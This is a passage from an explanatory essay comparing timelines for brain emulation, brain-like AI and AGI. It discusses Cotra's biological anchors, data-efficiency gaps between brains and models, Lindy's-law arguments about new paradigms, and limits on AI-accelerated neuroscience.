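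This record suggests that people usually recognise a method in the brain only after someone has invented it, which is some evidence against expecting a brain map to reveal an unknown algorithm. It is weaker evidence against brain-like AI, because engineers could arrive at the brain's principles without studying brains, and Byrnes would count the result as brain-like AI. The record may also understate what neuroscience could contribute, since nobody has ever had a complete map of a mammal's brain to learn from.

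Brain data might help AI even without a new theory. Marblestone describes training a network to label pictures and also to predict the brain activity of someone looking at them. The second task might push the network towards categories more like a person's and make it harder to fool. In related work, Joel Dapello placed a model of the early visual cortex in front of a convolutional network, which improved some of its results. The obstacle is that brain recordings cost much more to collect than labelled pictures.

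### The dates people have given

Forecasts for brain emulation, brain-like AI and AI in general are easier to compare side by side. Two of the most recent come from Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI's progress in mathematics has shortened his forecast. Erdil gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month.

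| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly | In 3–8 years |
| Schons | Emulation of a mouse brain | 2030s |
| Schons | Emulation of a human brain | By the late 2040s |
| Byrnes | A new kind of AI, probably brain-like, that leads to superintelligence | "Probably" 5–25 years from 2025 |
| Marblestone | Transformative AI of some kind | In roughly 10 years |
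| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Schons calls his dates optimistic. Each depends on success at the previous stage, and he says the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

Costs could also fall faster than he expects. Marblestone points out that the first human genome cost about $3 billion, and the price dropped roughly a million-fold in ten years after companies switched to reading many fragments of DNA at once. He hopes optical microscopes will reduce the cost of connectomes in a similar way. But cheap scans would not show how synapses learn, which people would also need to know to build an emulation.

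Marblestone's ten-year forecast is for AI, not for a map of the brain. He thinks a concerted effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars could make real progress on brain mapping in that time. He wants maps of a complete mouse brain, the steering part of a human brain, and whole brains from several mammals with different social instincts. He concedes that this work will hardly matter if AI transforms the world within a few years.

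Byrnes gives a wider range because he is forecasting when somebody will have an idea. He assumes that the core of the brain's learning method is fairly simple and that nobody has to understand the rest of the brain first. If the method has hundreds of interdependent parts, his forecast would be much too early. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still treats brain-like AGI as a different kind of AI from today's language models.

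Patel's forecast doesn't rely on neuroscience, but it will hold only if recent progress in mathematics carries over to fields where answers are harder to check. Erdil is more cautious, giving about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. But even his median date for full automation is several years earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

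The performance of current systems also suggests that other kinds of AI would arrive first. Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The index covers freelance projects that clients have already defined, so a high score would not meet Byrnes's standard of founding a company and running it for years. Still, these systems already do some of the work that an AGI would do, and neuroscientists have not yet convincingly emulated a worm.

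### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how much computing AGI will need, without studying how the brain works. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report on "biological anchors", whose history Scott Alexander tells in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She estimated the computing needed to train an AGI in several ways. Some estimates started from the human brain, and one counted all the computation in animal brains over evolution. She weighted the estimates, projected how quickly computing would grow, and arrived at a date for AGI in the early 2050s.

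One of the brain-based estimates counts the operations a brain performs while growing up and getting an education. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith's central guess was that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match what a brain does. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total would be about 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in 2022, twenty times as many, and GPT-4 was not an AGI. Byrnes would take this as a sign that the brain has a better method, though Carlsmith's guess could also be far too low.

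Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with brains. She expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, based mainly on a study of how efficiently programs learned to classify images. At the frontier of AI, the improvement was closer to 200% a year. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on her estimate of this rate than on any other main part of the model.

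Together with faster growth in computing itself, this meant that effective computing grew by about 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6. To see how much that matters, suppose that AGI needed a trillion times more effective computing than was available in 2020:

- At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years, or about 2042
- At 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years, or about 2032

When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of Tom Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right, but one badly estimated growth rate can evidently shift a forecast by more than a decade. Schons's forecast depends on several growth rates that are no easier to estimate.

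### How much data people need

The best argument for studying the brain is that people learn from so little experience. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on about 18 years of human games and then some 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year. If the brain has a method that accounts for this difference, finding it could matter even to companies that already have enormous models.

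*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) argues that most of the difference has other causes. One is that people bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster by sight. People who had finished the ordinary version in under two minutes needed more than twenty for the disguised one.

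Children also take in much more than words. The post estimates that both eyes together send about 12 million bits of distinct information to the brain each second:

- A child's vision to age 12: 1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- A large text collection for training AI: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

A token is a word or part of a word. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the language model, although much of what people see is repetitive.

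Byrnes replied that people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child receives less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of what the text collection contains. The post assumes that the other senses together provide roughly as much data as vision, in which case blindness would only halve the total. Byrnes hadn't checked his figure, and the post's is also a rough guess. But blind children learn so well that any explanation that depends on the quantity of visual data has a serious problem.

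Another proposed explanation is size. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, while outsiders guess that one of the largest AI models has about 10 trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Larger models do need less data to reach a given level of performance. The usual formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind study, and Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its constants in 2024:

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

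*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. For a model with 10 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the last two terms come to 0.0145 + 0.0221 = 0.0366. Making the model 15 times larger reduces the *N* term to 0.0057. The larger model could then reach the same error with about 16 trillion tokens, which is only 2.5 times fewer, and even an infinitely large model would need 10 trillion.

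The formula describes one kind of network, and applying it here means extrapolating well beyond the models that researchers tested, so it can't rule out that brains benefit more from size. But it doesn't support the idea that size explains a gap of five orders of magnitude.

The post's most promising explanation is that brains learn partly by imagining what would happen. AI researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning. A program learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises on the predictions. EfficientZero V2, which works this way, beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. In one of the others, Private Eye, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for the human player, apparently because it had to explore for a long time between rewards.

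Byrnes argues that comparisons between such programs and people should count the imagined games. People mostly aren't paying attention to the world while they replay the past or plan a move, so this kind of practice uses up some of the same waking hours. He finds it implausible that people unconsciously run enormous numbers of extra simulations.

He also proposes a fairer comparison, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing program would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. The post's author answers that the computer in a car may be too small. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion four-bit parameters. The brain has several thousand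 times as many synapses.

The author puts a 60% chance on a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but concedes that AI still lacks some algorithmic ideas, especially for learning continuously from experience. That concession brings the author much closer to Byrnes's position. They disagree more about how much computing the missing ideas will require. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could train an AGI from scratch, while the author expects training to take at least a thousand times more computing than such a card can provide, because imagining and replaying experience takes a lot of computation.

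Engineers have found ways to train AI on less data without studying the brain. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a language model on patterns from simple grid programs before giving it any text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns were more helpful than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text at the same stage.

AI may be able to do people's jobs without learning as efficiently as they do. A company can train a system once, at great expense, and then run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas every new employee has to learn separately. Poor data efficiency is an obstacle to automation only where the work keeps changing or examples are scarce. Brain research could help most with that kind of work, but much automation could happen without it.

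### How long a new paradigm would take

Some people conclude from these gaps that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach to AI, and must therefore be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes that needing a new paradigm would make AGI distant. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, in which a successor to today's models could share most of their ancestry.

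His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. If the transformer was a wrong turn, as sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus tend to think, researchers would have to go back only to 2017, and they could keep deep learning and the chips and data centres that companies have built since.

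Alexander estimates the delay using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was introduced nine years ago, so the next idea of similar importance might take another nine years. He suspects it would come sooner, because many more people now work on AI.

One reason for doubt is the 43-year gap in his own list, between 1967 and 2010. A researcher who applied Lindy's law in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by 1985. The rule also can't be used to estimate how many more ideas AGI needs. If it needs five, and each depends on the one before, even short delays add up.

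Other critics point out that language models are the main reason anyone expects AGI soon. If those models stopped improving, AI's success since 2017 would no longer be much of a guide to the future. The experience of neuroscientists, who have looked for the brain's method for over a century, might be a better guide.

Alexander's argument holds up fairly well against the first objection, because researchers in 1967 could not have run modern deep learning even if somebody had handed them the program. Today's researchers can test a promising idea almost at once. According to a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central to training every leading model in about a year. The other objection is harder to answer, since fast testing doesn't help until somebody has the right idea.

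Eliezer Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning against Cotra's forecast, arguing that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then. So far the existing methods have kept improving, and the new paradigm he expected hasn't appeared. If companies do come to need one, they will presumably try many approaches, and studying the brain will be only one of them.

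### How much AI can speed up neuroscience

AI might also do much of the neuroscience, so that reverse-engineering the brain takes less time than the slower forecasts predict. It has already made tracing neurons far cheaper, and it can write better models for forecasting brain activity. How much time this saves depends on the remaining steps.

Under Wellcome's 2023 plan for a mouse connectome, AI could reduce the cost far more than the time. Proofreading made up at least 95% of the estimated cost, so an AI that did it for nothing would make the project at least 20 times cheaper. But the plan allowed up to 17 years, including about five for imaging. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only about three times faster. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but someone would have to build and run them.

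Recording living brains is further behind. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons thinks a full recording should sample every neuron 200 times a second. That means 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse, or 700 times the current rate, and 17.2 trillion for a person, or 860,000 times the current rate. AI can design better sensors and fill in some missing data, but the scattering of light in brain tissue will still limit optical recording.

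Some problems that look physical are partly software problems. A crawling worm twists into shapes that no current program can follow, so researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. Better tracking software might fix that quite soon. But no software can shorten the month a mouse needs to learn some tasks.

Delays like that add up when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose each round needs mice with a new genetic marker. The mice take about two months to grow up and a month to learn, and preparing and imaging small samples of their brains takes a few more weeks. Four rounds would take over a year, even if an AI analysed each result and planned the next experiment overnight. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps like these. He adds that many of the steps rely on lab skills that people take years to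 acquire, and that researchers may find they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule instead of a few.

An AI that could run this whole programme, including choosing the experiments and interpreting the results, would already be close to AGI. It would probably exist before the mouse experiments were finished, and even longer before the first scan of a human brain. Finding the brain's learning method might take much less laboratory work than emulation, so AI could speed up that search more, particularly if the evidence is already in the published literature, as Byrnes suspects.

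Emulation could still come first if other kinds of AI stalled. Someone might give human emulation a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and other kinds of AGI a 25% chance of not arriving by then. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 5%. But a stall in AI would also leave neuroscientists without the better tools they were counting on, so the real chance would be lower. A deliberate halt to AGI development would be better for emulation, because neuroscientists could keep using existing AI.
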